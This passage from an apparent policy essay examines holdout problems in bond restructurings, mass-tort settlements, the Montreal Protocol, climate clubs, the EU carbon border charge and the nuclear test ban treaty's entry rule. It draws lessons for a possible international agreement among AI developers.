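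The creditors won limits on both tactics in the new bonds. A government may rearrange the pools only if holders of two-thirds of the original pool approved the offer, or if holders get five business days to withdraw their votes. It must wait three years to use Pac-Man unless holders of more than 75% of all the bonds accepted the first offer. Two of Argentina's lawyers later argued that commentators had misunderstood the tactics and that investors ended up embracing them, according to *The Argentine 2020 Restructuring Drama* (Credit Slips, 2021), but investors accepted them only with these limits.

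### The last 5% at the World Trade Center

More than 10,000 rescue and cleanup workers sued New York City over illnesses they developed after working in the ruins of the World Trade Center. A 2010 settlement offered them $625 million if 95% accepted and $712.5 million if all did. By the deadline 95.1% had accepted, so the workers missed out on up to $87.5 million.

*Governing the Anticommons in Aggregate Litigation* (Rave, 2013) points out that the city was offering more than twice as much per person for the last 5% as for the first 95%. With 10,000 claimants, that comes to about $66,000 each for the first 9,500 and $175,000 each for the last 500. But all the workers would have shared the extra money, so if everyone had signed, the average payment would have risen by only about $5,500. A worker who thought his claim was worth far more than average had little reason to sign for that increase.

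Those who signed could have paid enough to change such a worker's mind. On these round figures, the 9,510 signers would have gained about $53 million in total from full participation, so they could have paid each of the 490 refusers more than $100,000 on top of the normal share and still broken even. But thousands of people would have had to agree on the payments, and any one of the 490 could have demanded most of the $53 million.

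Rave calls this an anticommons, in which too many people have the right to block the use of a resource. It is the opposite of an overgrazed common, which too many people have the right to use. Some people refuse in order to get more, but the effort of finding and persuading everybody can be enough to prevent a deal.

The city had good reasons to pay so much to settle with the last few claimants. People with the strongest claims tend to stay out of a group settlement, and defending a handful of lawsuits costs almost as much as defending many. After the makers of the diet drug fen-phen announced a generous but incomplete settlement, 90,000 of the strongest claimants opted out and a large number of new claims arrived, many of them dubious.

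Some deals fall between the smooth and harsh versions of the five-developer example. Rave describes settlements whose value rises unevenly as more people join, with a big jump near some threshold. This pattern may be the most realistic for AI if most of the danger comes from the few developers closest to the frontier. It could then make sense to pay a lot to bring in one of those developers, even if the agreement never includes everyone.

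The American Law Institute, which proposes reforms of American law, offers an alternative to buying out each refuser separately. It would let clients who share a lawyer agree in advance to accept whatever a large majority of them decides, subject to a court's review of the terms. Rave supports the idea because the group could then promise the defendant that nobody would sue later. Critics reply that clients cannot judge a division of the money before they know the terms, and that lawyers will favor the majority whose votes they need.

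### A veto or a price

The law protected the right to refuse differently in these cases, and Calabresi and Melamed's distinction between property, liability and inalienability rules helps describe how. Without a voting clause, a property rule protects a bondholder's right to refuse, so anyone who wants to buy that right must pay the holder's price. The workers' right was closer to inalienable, because legal ethics rules in all fifty states require a lawyer who settles many clients' claims together to get each client's consent once the terms are known, and clients may not waive that right beforehand.

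A collective action clause replaces the bondholder's veto with something like a liability rule, but the other creditors set the price rather than a court. This protects outvoted bondholders as long as the majority must accept the same terms, but much less if those who vote yes get something extra.

*Freezeout, Compensation Rules, and Voting Equilibria* (At, Béal and Morand, 2015) bears on what the outvoted should receive. It models a buyer who wants the property of several owners and needs a set majority to accept. If the vote passes, the owners who accepted get the buyer's offer, and the others get court-ordered compensation. In one example, ten owners each value their property at 1, the buyer values the ten properties together at 15, and seven owners must accept. Each owner accepts with a probability that depends on the offer and the compensation. The article reports the gains, and the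 offers and chances of success can be calculated from its equations.

| Court pays each outvoted owner | Buyer's best offer | Chance that the vote passes | Buyer's expected gain | Owners' total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% | 5.0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.30 | 80% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.32 | 65% | 0.9 | 2.3 |

If the court compensates the owners only for their losses, the deal always goes through, but the buyer keeps the whole gain. This is one of the philosopher Robert Nozick's objections to overriding people's refusals and compensating them afterwards. Somewhat higher compensation forces the buyer to share the gain. Beyond a point, raising compensation hurts the owners too. Each hopes to be outvoted and collect the larger sum, so the vote fails more often, and when compensation reaches about 2.7, nobody accepts.

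In the model, paying the outvoted what the buyer offered everyone else has the same result as paying them 1. Refusing gains an owner nothing, so all ten accept and the buyer offers the bare minimum. Equal treatment protects the minority from the majority but leaves the whole group unprotected from the buyer. When the court fixes compensation in advance, requiring a larger majority always raises the buyer's expected profit, because each owner worries more about making the deal fail. These results depend on a buyer who makes a single offer to owners who cannot organize. Ecuador's bondholders formed three committees and negotiated, so they were in a stronger position than the owners in the model.

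At and colleagues also show that a deal that destroys value can pass only if the outvoted get no more than they already had. Suppose the ten properties are worth 1 each to their owners but only 9 in total to the buyer, and the outvoted get nothing. An owner who expects the others to accept will take 0.5, because refusing would mean losing the property for nothing. If all ten accept, the buyer gains 4 and the owners lose 5.

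Courts often don't know what a property is worth to its owner. Kominers and Weyl propose a way to assemble land that doesn't rely on courts' valuations. Each owner gets a fixed share of the buyer's payment, based for example on the assessed value of the plots. The owners report what their plots are worth to them, and the sale goes ahead if the offer covers the total. In the simplest version, an owner whose report changes the outcome pays a tax equal to the harm this does to the other owners.

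For example, two owners with equal shares receive an offer of $1,000 for their land. If their plots are worth $600 and $300 to them, the sale goes ahead and each gets $500, so the first owner loses $100. She could stop the sale by exaggerating her plot's value, but an owner who blocks a sale owes a tax equal to the other owners' loss, which here is $200. The scheme guarantees that the owners as a group never sell for less than the land is worth to them, but an individual owner may get less than her plot is worth to her.

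### When the majority takes from the minority

Rules made to overcome holdouts can also let a majority take value from the minority. Lubben's *Holdout Panic* describes how this happened in 2020 at three American companies, Serta, Boardriders and TriMark. At each company, a simple majority of the lenders voted to allow new debt that would rank ahead of all other debt. They then provided new money and exchanged their own old loans for the new debt, which left the other lenders ranked behind them. At two of the companies, the majority also removed most of the contractual protections from the other lenders' loans.

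Suppose a company worth 60 owes 10 to each of ten lenders. If they all rank equally, each gets 6. If six of them move to the front of the repayment order, each recovers the full 10 and the other four get nothing, although the company is worth no more than before. The same device defeated the holdouts in Yu's three-creditor example. It works the same way whether the lenders at the back refused a fair offer or never got one.

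American bankruptcy law requires a plan to treat all the claims in a class alike, but many deals now pay more to the creditors who sign up in support. In *How Holdouts Put Restructuring at Risk*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Lubben argues that fear of holdouts led judges to weaken the old protections step by step, each time in response to an obnoxious refuser. By reading the equal-treatment rule narrowly, judges also gave creditors a reason to acquire blocking stakes and trade them for special terms. When he wrote in 2021, no court had stopped any of the three loan deals.

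The obvious safeguard is to enforce equal treatment strictly, so that the majority can't vote itself a better deal. Rave would allow compulsion only with a procedure that divides the gains fairly, such as review by a judge. The work of At and colleagues suggests that outvoted parties should also end up no worse off than before. Among the five developers, the objector would then get back at least the 2 it loses when compelled to join.

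### What states would have to do without

All these remedies need a court whose orders someone will obey. Argentina defied the New York court for years, and the court prevailed only because it could give orders to banks. An AI treaty has no obvious equivalent to those banks. The companies that make advanced chips come closest, but they answer to governments that would be parties to the dispute. The UN Security Council can bind states, and the IMF describes one case in which a Council resolution helped with a debt restructuring, in Iraq. But the United States and China can each veto Council resolutions.

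The remedies also depend on measuring losses in money. A bond's face value determines how many votes its owner has and how much the government owes. A state that gives up a lead in AI may also lose some of its military security, which has no market price, so nobody could say with confidence what would compensate it. Votes would be hard to assign too, because counting by population, by computing power or by one vote per state would each produce different losers, and every state could work out beforehand which method suited it.

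Bondholders also agreed to the voting rule by buying bonds that contained it, usually before they knew which side of a vote they would be on, and anyone who disliked it could buy something else. Members of an AI treaty could accept majority voting in the same way, but the rule would not bind states that never joined, and a state that expected to lose the votes would have good reason to stay out. Such rules also spread slowly. Almost six years after the IMF endorsed the newest clauses, about half of the international government bonds in circulation still lacked them.

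AI developers within one country are better placed because they already answer to the same courts and could sign a contract with a voting rule before any of them knows who will be ahead when they vote.

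## The ozone treaty: trade bans and funding for states outside

In the 1980s no court could order a state to stop using CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. CFCs were useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, so each state had a reason to keep using them while others gave them up. Yet the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which first cut CFCs and later banned them, now has 198 parties. None has withdrawn, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). World production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 tons in 2016, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The treaty combined bans on trade with states outside it and funding to encourage them to join, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

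### The terms of 1987

Under the original text, printed in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. Eleven small users could therefore not bring it into force, but any group of states with more than a third of consumption could block it by not ratifying. It took effect on 1 January 1989. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of CFCs that year, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998.

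Article 4 gave members a year to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties. Within three years they had to list products that contain the chemicals, and then ban imports of those too. They also had to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

The rules on exports were looser at first. From 1993 developing members could not sell the chemicals to non-parties, while industrial members could, but had to count those sales as their own consumption. Suppose an industrial member with a consumption limit of 100 tonnes made 120 and sold 20 to a non-party. Before 1993 its consumption counted as 100 tonnes, but afterwards it counted as 120. To stay within its limit, the country had to either end the sales or use 20 tonnes less at home.

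A non-party could avoid the import bans if it submitted data showing that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and trade rules, and a meeting of the members found that it did. The bans were therefore aimed at free riding rather than at refusal to join.

For poor states, joining was easier than complying from outside. A developing country could delay every deadline by ten years as long as its use of the chemicals stayed below 0.3 kg per person. Only members could claim the delay, so an outsider that wanted an exception to the trade bans had to meet the rich countries' deadlines.

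Other states that joined late had to meet every limit already in force, which removed one of the rewards for waiting. Members also agreed in advance that if they could not reach consensus on tighter limits for the listed chemicals, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption could bind everyone, including those who voted no.

### Why China and India waited

China and India stayed out at first. Both governments objected that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, and that their own people were only beginning to buy refrigerators. They wanted money and technology to switch to substitutes, which Western chemical companies largely controlled. The 1987 text had members "undertake to facilitate" aid and access to technology, but it did not specify an amount or create a fund.

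China and India mattered because of the CFCs they might use later. They had about 2 billion people between them in 1990, and at 0.3 kg per person they would have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, half of world production in 1986. Both also had their own CFC factories, so treaty members could not cut off their supply.

In June 1990 the members met in London and agreed to end CFC production by 2000, tighten the rules on trade with non-parties and create a way to pay developing countries' costs, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The Multilateral Fund began work in 1991 with a three-year budget of $160 million. The members were willing to add up to $80 million if more developing countries joined, chiefly with China and India in mind. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992.

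The Fund's budget rose to $510 million for 1994–1996 and stayed between $450 million and $573 million for each three-year period until 2023. By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion in total and the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Developing countries have ended more than 756,000 tonnes of annual consumption with the Fund's help. The Fund spent very roughly $5,000 a tonne, although some of the money went to later work on other gases.

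### What brought the members in

The table counts today's parties by the year each joined, using the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*.

| End of year | Parties | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 30 | Enough states had ratified |
| 1989 | 52 | The treaty took effect |
| 1990 | 65 | The import ban began; members agreed the London terms |
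| 1991 | 73 | The Fund opened; China joined |
| 1992 | 96 | The London amendment took effect; India joined |
| 1993 | 130 | The export restrictions began |
| 1999 | 171 | The first delayed limits reached developing countries |
| 2019 | 198 | The latest party joined |

States may have joined to avoid losing trade, which is a common explanation for this growth, or to get money from the Fund. The timing of the fastest growth, 57 new members in 1992 and 1993, fits both explanations equally well, because the export restrictions began in January 1993 and the Fund had recently started paying out.

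The earlier years are more informative. Of the 22 parties that joined in 1989, 17 were developing countries, and nobody had yet promised them a fund. The coming import ban and the ten-year delay may have been enough to persuade them. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which all joined that year, had export industries that a ban on products could hurt.

China and India are evidence against relying on the bans alone. The import ban had been due for more than 17 months when China joined and 29 months when India did, and both joined only after the offer of money. The stricter trade rules due in 1993 may also have influenced them, so their timing does not prove that money was decisive. But it does suggest that the ban was too weak a threat against large countries that could supply themselves.

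Cheap substitutes and the small number of producers probably do more to explain why the first 30 members joined. These members included the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and most of Western Europe, which made and used most of the world's CFCs, and a few companies could supply substitutes. In March 1988, before the treaty took effect, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. The benefits were also large. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* estimates that the treaty has prevented hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer.

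Substitutes and trade bans are compatible explanations, because substitutes reduce the penalty a treaty needs. Each of the five developers saves 3 by staying out. If a substitute cut the cost of slowing down from 5 to 2.5, staying out would save only 0.5, and a penalty of 1 would be enough.

In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to an amendment to cut HFCs, gases that replaced CFCs and do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. The amendment's ban on trade with non-parties does not start until 2033, yet 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. So a treaty that offers funding can attract most states before any trade ban applies. But some may have joined because they expect the ban, and all had already spent years cooperating under the original treaty.

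### How a trade ban can tip a group

Barrett's theory of stable coalitions implies that a demanding treaty should keep few members unless something enforces it. The London terms required cuts twice as large as the original treaty's, yet membership tripled over the next decade or so. Barrett would expect this if the trade bans and payments changed states' incentives.

Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) outline a later version of his argument, in which the reward for joining depends on how many others have joined. When a treaty restricts production, its members may lose business to countries outside it, so pollution moves instead of falling, which economists call leakage. A trade ban stops this leakage and makes staying out more costly as membership grows.

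Suppose the five developers are countries instead, and that each pair does trade worth 2 to each side. Members refuse to trade with outsiders. If two countries have joined, a third would lose 7 by joining: 3 from its own restraint and 4 in trade with the two countries still outside. It would lose only 4 by staying out, from trade with the two members, so it stays out. But if three countries have joined, the next would lose 5 by joining and 6 by staying out, so it joins. The last country would then lose 3 by joining and 8 by staying out.

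Full membership and no membership are therefore both stable, and the hard part is getting four countries to join. A participation threshold of four solves this by protecting the countries that sign first, since the treaty doesn't bind them until four have joined. The ozone treaty had both a threshold and a trade ban, and each made the other more useful.

Outsiders must also believe that members will enforce the ban. In this example, each of the four members loses 2 by refusing to trade with the last outsider, so they would be tempted to let the ban lapse. The ozone treaty's import ban was easier to enforce because it protected members' chemical companies from foreign competitors that faced no limits.

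Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that the ozone treaty's approach would carry over easily to climate change. He argues that a border tax matching the domestic carbon price stops leakage but leaves most of the incentive to free-ride. A trade penalty meant to force states to join can be blunt, but if it is strong enough to work, governments may be unwilling to impose it and others may regard it as illegitimate.

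The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no such penalty, and according to Barrett it attracted members mainly by requiring little of them. Russia received more emission allowances than it needed, and developing countries accepted no limits at all. The United States stayed out anyway. Canada joined and then let its emissions rise about 30% above its target.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and penalize non-members with a uniform percentage tariff on all their goods, regardless of carbon content. He preferred this to a tax on carbon content because it is simpler, and because most emissions come from activities such as domestic electricity generation that such a tax would hardly touch.

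Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Each region compares the cost of cutting its emissions with the climate damage it would avoid and the tariffs it would pay or collect, and joins if it would be better off. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable groups barely cut emissions. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $100, many stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

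The higher carbon price makes it much harder to get countries to join. As a rough example, suppose exports to the club make up 10% of a country's income, and a $25 carbon price would cost it 0.1% of its income. A 3% tariff would cost it up to 0.3%, so it joins. But a higher carbon price requires more emissions cuts, and each additional cut is more expensive, so the total cost rises roughly with the square of the price. At $100, joining would cost the country about 1.6% of its income. A 10% tariff would cost it at most 1%, so it would do better to stay out.

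A modest tariff is also a more credible threat than a trade ban, because members collect the revenue and, if they are large buyers, foreign sellers may lower their prices to keep selling to them.

That advantage may disappear if outsiders retaliate. Nordhaus would change trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. But the World Trade Organization (WTO) can change its basic rule of equal treatment only if every member accepts, so each outsider in the WTO would hold a veto. Barrett describes a case in which lawful retaliation worked. After the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002 and lost a WTO case over them, the EU prepared tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. A powerful state outside a climate club could use the same tactic against it.

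Trade law is a problem even if nobody retaliates. WTO rules allow some exceptions for environmental measures, but not if they discriminate arbitrarily between countries. A tariff on every product, including those made with almost no carbon emissions, is hard to justify under these exceptions. The ozone treaty's bans were easier to defend because they covered only the harmful chemicals and related products, and because states outside the treaty could be exempted if they complied with it. No state has challenged the bans in a trade dispute.

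Poor countries also object that a uniform tariff punishes them for a problem they did little to cause. Some may lose by joining, and the tariff would only give them a choice between two losses. The best reply is to combine the tariff with payments and later deadlines, as the ozone treaty did, but that depends on donors continuing to pay. The treaty's expert panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, as allAfrica reported, and only $360 million of that is new money. New contributions for the previous three years were $525.6 million, based on figures in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*.

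### The EU's carbon border charge

Since 1 January 2026 the EU has charged for the carbon emitted in making certain imports, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertilizer. The National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) explains that importers must buy certificates whose price follows that of the EU's own emission allowances. This is the milder of Barrett's two measures. It offsets a difference in carbon prices rather than punishing a country for staying outside an agreement.

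The EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) can give other governments a reason to tax carbon. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide and the importer owes the full charge of €160. If the exporting country charges its steelmaker €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer can deduct €60 and pays the EU €100. The total is still €160, but the exporting country's government collects €60 of it. According to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, the foreign carbon price qualifies only if it covers goods sold at home as well as exports, and importers can deduct only what the producer paid after any rebates. A government that wants the revenue therefore can't charge for exports alone.

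The EU's deduction rules recognize carbon pricing systems in Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, among others. Turkey, China and India were also the three largest sources of covered imports in the first week of January, according to SteelOrbis' *CBAM implementation begins smoothly* (2026). These pricing systems are weak evidence that the charge changes policy, because South Korea and China, for example, launched theirs before the EU adopted it. The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* reports that Norway and Iceland will apply the charge from January 2027, but both already took part in the EU's carbon market and were never holdouts.

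The EU's carbon border charge has shown more clearly how outsiders can avoid a narrow penalty. A company with one clean steel plant and one dirty plant can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere without cutting emissions, which the EU calls resource shuffling. The Council of the EU's negotiating position would have required importers of high-risk goods to prove that this had not happened, according to Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026). Companies can also turn steel into products that the charge does not cover. In December 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to add 417 such products from 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*.

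It is too early to measure any effect of the charge on world emissions, since importers will not hand over their first certificates until 2027. The charge has not led to a wider agreement. The UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without an overall pact. Sources in the Turkish presidency said the EU had objected to provisions on trade, while the EU blamed the text's treatment of fossil fuels, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

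### What an AI agreement would need

An AI agreement could use the same method only if its members controlled something that outsiders needed and could not make for themselves. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate. Suppose the fifth developer would lose 4 without access to them, more than the 3 it saves by staying out. If it could get a third of its chips from a factory at home, the penalty would fall to about 2.7 and the developer would stay out.

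A trade ban is harder to use for AI than for CFCs because it takes effect more slowly. Refrigerators leak and factories use up their stocks, so a country without its own supply soon runs short under a CFC ban. Chips keep working for years, so an outsider that had already bought enough of them could finish a dangerous project before the ban had much effect, and could build its own chip factories in the meantime. Members would therefore have to restrict sales early, possibly before they had agreed on anything else.

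The penalty would also have to hurt members less than outsiders, which depends partly on its form. Refusing to buy AI services from outsiders would resemble the CFC import ban, because it would protect the members' own AI companies. But it would deter only outsiders that depended on those sales, and a state building AI for its military might not care. Refusing to sell chips would affect that state more, but the members' chipmakers would lose a customer and have a reason to lobby against the restrictions for as long as they lasted.

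## The nuclear test ban: a treaty that any of 44 states can block

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), it takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it, so any one of them can block it by not ratifying. The ozone treaty's entry rule, by contrast, required a set number of states and share of consumption without naming particular states. By September 2026 the test ban treaty had 179 ratifications but was still not in force, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

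Annex 2 lists 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva that negotiated the treaty. The states that insisted on this criterion wanted to bind eight countries in particular. Five were the nuclear powers that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other three were India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed outside the NPT and either had nuclear weapons or could build them. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) traces how the attempt to bind these eight led to a rule that gave each of the 44 states a veto.

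### How the list came about

Most delegations wanted a looser rule. Japan proposed that any 30 ratifications should be enough, while Australia and Indonesia suggested 60. The United States insisted only that the five nuclear powers ratify. Britain, Russia and China also wanted to require ratification by India, Israel and Pakistan, and Egypt and Pakistan supported them. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia saw the treaty chiefly as a way to put some legal limit on the three additional states. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, reasoned that a strict rule would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated.

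In March 1996 Britain suggested a formula that covered only the eight. Japan and South Africa feared that it would give the three outsiders official standing as nuclear powers, and India and Israel complained that it singled them out. The negotiators therefore looked for a neutral-sounding list that included all eight. In May the chair, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed a list of the 37 states due to host certain monitoring stations and laboratories. India withdrew its stations from the network in response, and at the end of June Ramaker switched to the list of 44.

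India had warned for months that it would not sign. It argued that a test ban would keep the five powers ahead by freezing weapons development at different levels, unless they also agreed to eliminate their weapons within ten years. Other delegations doubted India's sincerity, partly because it would not help other non-aligned states strengthen the treaty's language on disarmament. Whether India was sincere or just wanted to keep the option to test hardly mattered. George Perkovich, an American analyst of South Asia's nuclear politics, warned in June 1996 that a rule requiring India to join was self-defeating if India was unlikely to do so.

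In August India proposed that any 65 ratifications be enough to bring the treaty into force, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. That would have let India refuse to join without blocking the treaty, but the other states insisted on requiring India's ratification, which gave it a veto.

India already had a veto at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, and used it to block the text. Belgium then had the text issued as an official document, and Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. This bypassed India's veto over the text but left Article XIV in place. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Assembly that the treaty would never enter into force as long as it contained that article.

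Some of the states that insisted on the strict rule may have been bluffing. The British government told Weston to be more flexible in the last days of June, too late to have any effect. A former State Department official recalled a memo in which Russia proposed that, if the talks failed, the five powers should conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If that is true, Russia would have accepted a treaty without the three outsiders, but Ramaker did not know it. He had kept the rule strict because he feared one of the five would otherwise reject his whole draft.

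### The nine missing ratifications

In September 2026, nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it. The US Senate voted it down in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the status of the United States, according to Коммерсантъ's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Nine were also missing in January 2009, when Indonesia was on the list instead of Russia.

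Britain, Russia and China were worried about eight states, which did not include Egypt, Iran or North Korea. Those three had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they hold a veto over the test ban only because the list of 44 states had to look neutral.

Refusals also reinforce one another. Johnson describes Egypt as waiting for Israel and perhaps Iran, while the absence of the United States and Israel made it easier for Iran to stay out. Contrary to Weston's theory, Pakistan said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed.

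Even without such links, if each of the 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, all of them would ratify only about 10% of the time. In February 1996 Iran proposed a rule that required only 65 of the 68 states with nuclear technology to ratify. On the same assumption, enough states would ratify about 56% of the time.

The table applies several of the proposed rules to the ratifications of late 2026.

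| Entry rule | Met in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| All 44 states in Annex 2 (adopted) | No, nine are missing |
| 40 states, including the five nuclear powers (Sweden, 1993) | No, the United States, Russia and China are missing |
| 65 of 68 states with nuclear technology (Iran, February 1996) | No, at least nine are missing |
| Any 75 states after about five and a half years, unless one of them asks for a conference, which then needs a two-thirds majority to proceed (Ramaker, June 1996) | Almost certainly |
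| Any 65 states (India, August 1996) | Yes |

The last two rules would have brought the treaty into force, but without most of the states that might test. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only Britain and France currently have a ratification in place.

### What works anyway

Much of the treaty's machinery already operates. A preparatory commission, based in Vienna, has existed since November 1996. Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, describes a monitoring network of more than 300 stations and laboratories in over 90 countries. The network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected every test that North Korea declared.

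States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards. India, Pakistan and North Korea conducted all the declared tests since then, and none of them had signed. But the treaty accounts for only part of the decline. Russia, France and the United States had suspended testing before the negotiations began, although France resumed for a final series in 1995 and 1996. China is better evidence that the treaty mattered. It kept testing during the negotiations, then declared a moratorium after its last test on 29 July 1996, two months before it signed.

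The main thing members lack until the treaty is in force is the right to inspect the site of a suspicious event. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, and he accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Inspectors would be useful in a dispute like this because the monitoring stations might not detect a very small explosion.

The moratoria are also easy to end. A text for the 2025 conference of ratifying states, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), stresses that they lack the permanent and legally binding effect the treaty would have.

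### Changing the entry rule

The ratifying states cannot amend Article XIV, because the treaty's amendment procedure applies only once it is in force. Article XIV does allow them to hold conferences on speeding up ratification, but these decide by consensus. To satisfy India, Ramaker put on record in 1996 that the conferences could not impose sanctions.

Johnson proposes provisional application as a last resort. International law allows states to apply a treaty before it takes effect if the negotiating states agree in some way. The ratifying states would hold a special conference and adopt a short protocol that applied everything in the treaty except Article XIV. The protocol would cover every ratifying state that did not opt out, and a government that had signed the treaty but could not get it through its legislature could opt in. She wanted states to do this only if, by about 2012, just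 one or two holdouts remained and all efforts to persuade them had failed. There were still nine holdouts in 2026.

When Austria made a similar proposal during the negotiations, the United States objected that provisional application lacked full legal force, so a suspected violator would probably not let inspectors in. This weakness is real, because the states most likely to test would still be outside the arrangement. Provisional application might make testing politically harder, and it would give the monitoring system a firmer legal basis. But the ratifying states could have tried it long ago, which suggests that they see little to gain from a treaty among themselves.

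### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its outsiders

The NPT had a much looser rule for taking effect. It needed ratification by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, plus any 40 other states. It took effect in March 1970 without France, China, India, Israel or Pakistan. France and China joined in 1992, and by the end of 2008 the treaty had 189 members. Johnson thinks the NPT would probably never have taken effect if it had required ratification by every state with nuclear capabilities.

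The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater needed ratification by only the same three powers, and it was in force within three months. France never joined, but it stopped testing in the atmosphere after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice in 1973. A treaty can therefore put pressure on a state that never signed it.

The three powers had negotiated the 1963 treaty and had good reason to want the NPT, so requiring their ratification carried little risk. Annex 2, by contrast, required ratification by a state that had already refused to join.

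A treaty in force also gives its members benefits that outsiders don't get. When the Chemical Weapons Convention was about to take effect in 1997, the Clinton administration won over the US Senate partly by arguing that the United States would lose important posts and a say in decisions if it didn't ratify. A state that does not ratify the test ban gives up much less, because there is no full organization to exclude it from.

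The NPT lets the five recognized powers keep their weapons for the time being, while all other members get access to civilian nuclear technology and promise not to acquire weapons. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales. From 1992 its members generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to states outside the five that had not opened all their nuclear sites to international inspectors. This hurt India, which is short of uranium, but India still did not join the NPT. In 1998 India and Pakistan both tested weapons.

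In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its export rules. India agreed to let inspectors into its civilian reactors and repeated its promise not to test, but it kept its weapons and signed neither the test ban nor the NPT. The exemption partly worked as an inducement, because it secured inspections that decades of export controls had not. But it weakened the threat of exclusion, because countries that had given up the right to nuclear weapons saw India get much the same trade without doing so. Pakistan also wanted an exemption and did not get one, although China went on building reactors there. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, faced little American pressure to join the NPT. The penalty for staying outside thus came to depend on how useful a country was to the suppliers.

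North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first weapon in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions and tightened them after later tests, but North Korea kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. The sanctions also depend on states with vetoes. In 2024 Russia, which was by then getting ammunition from North Korea, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. Like the NPT, the test ban treaty lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The test ban requires six months' notice.

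### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

A veto has also shaped the longest-running arms-control talks on AI, which concern lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Not all of them use AI, but AI can make their behavior harder to predict or explain, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus.

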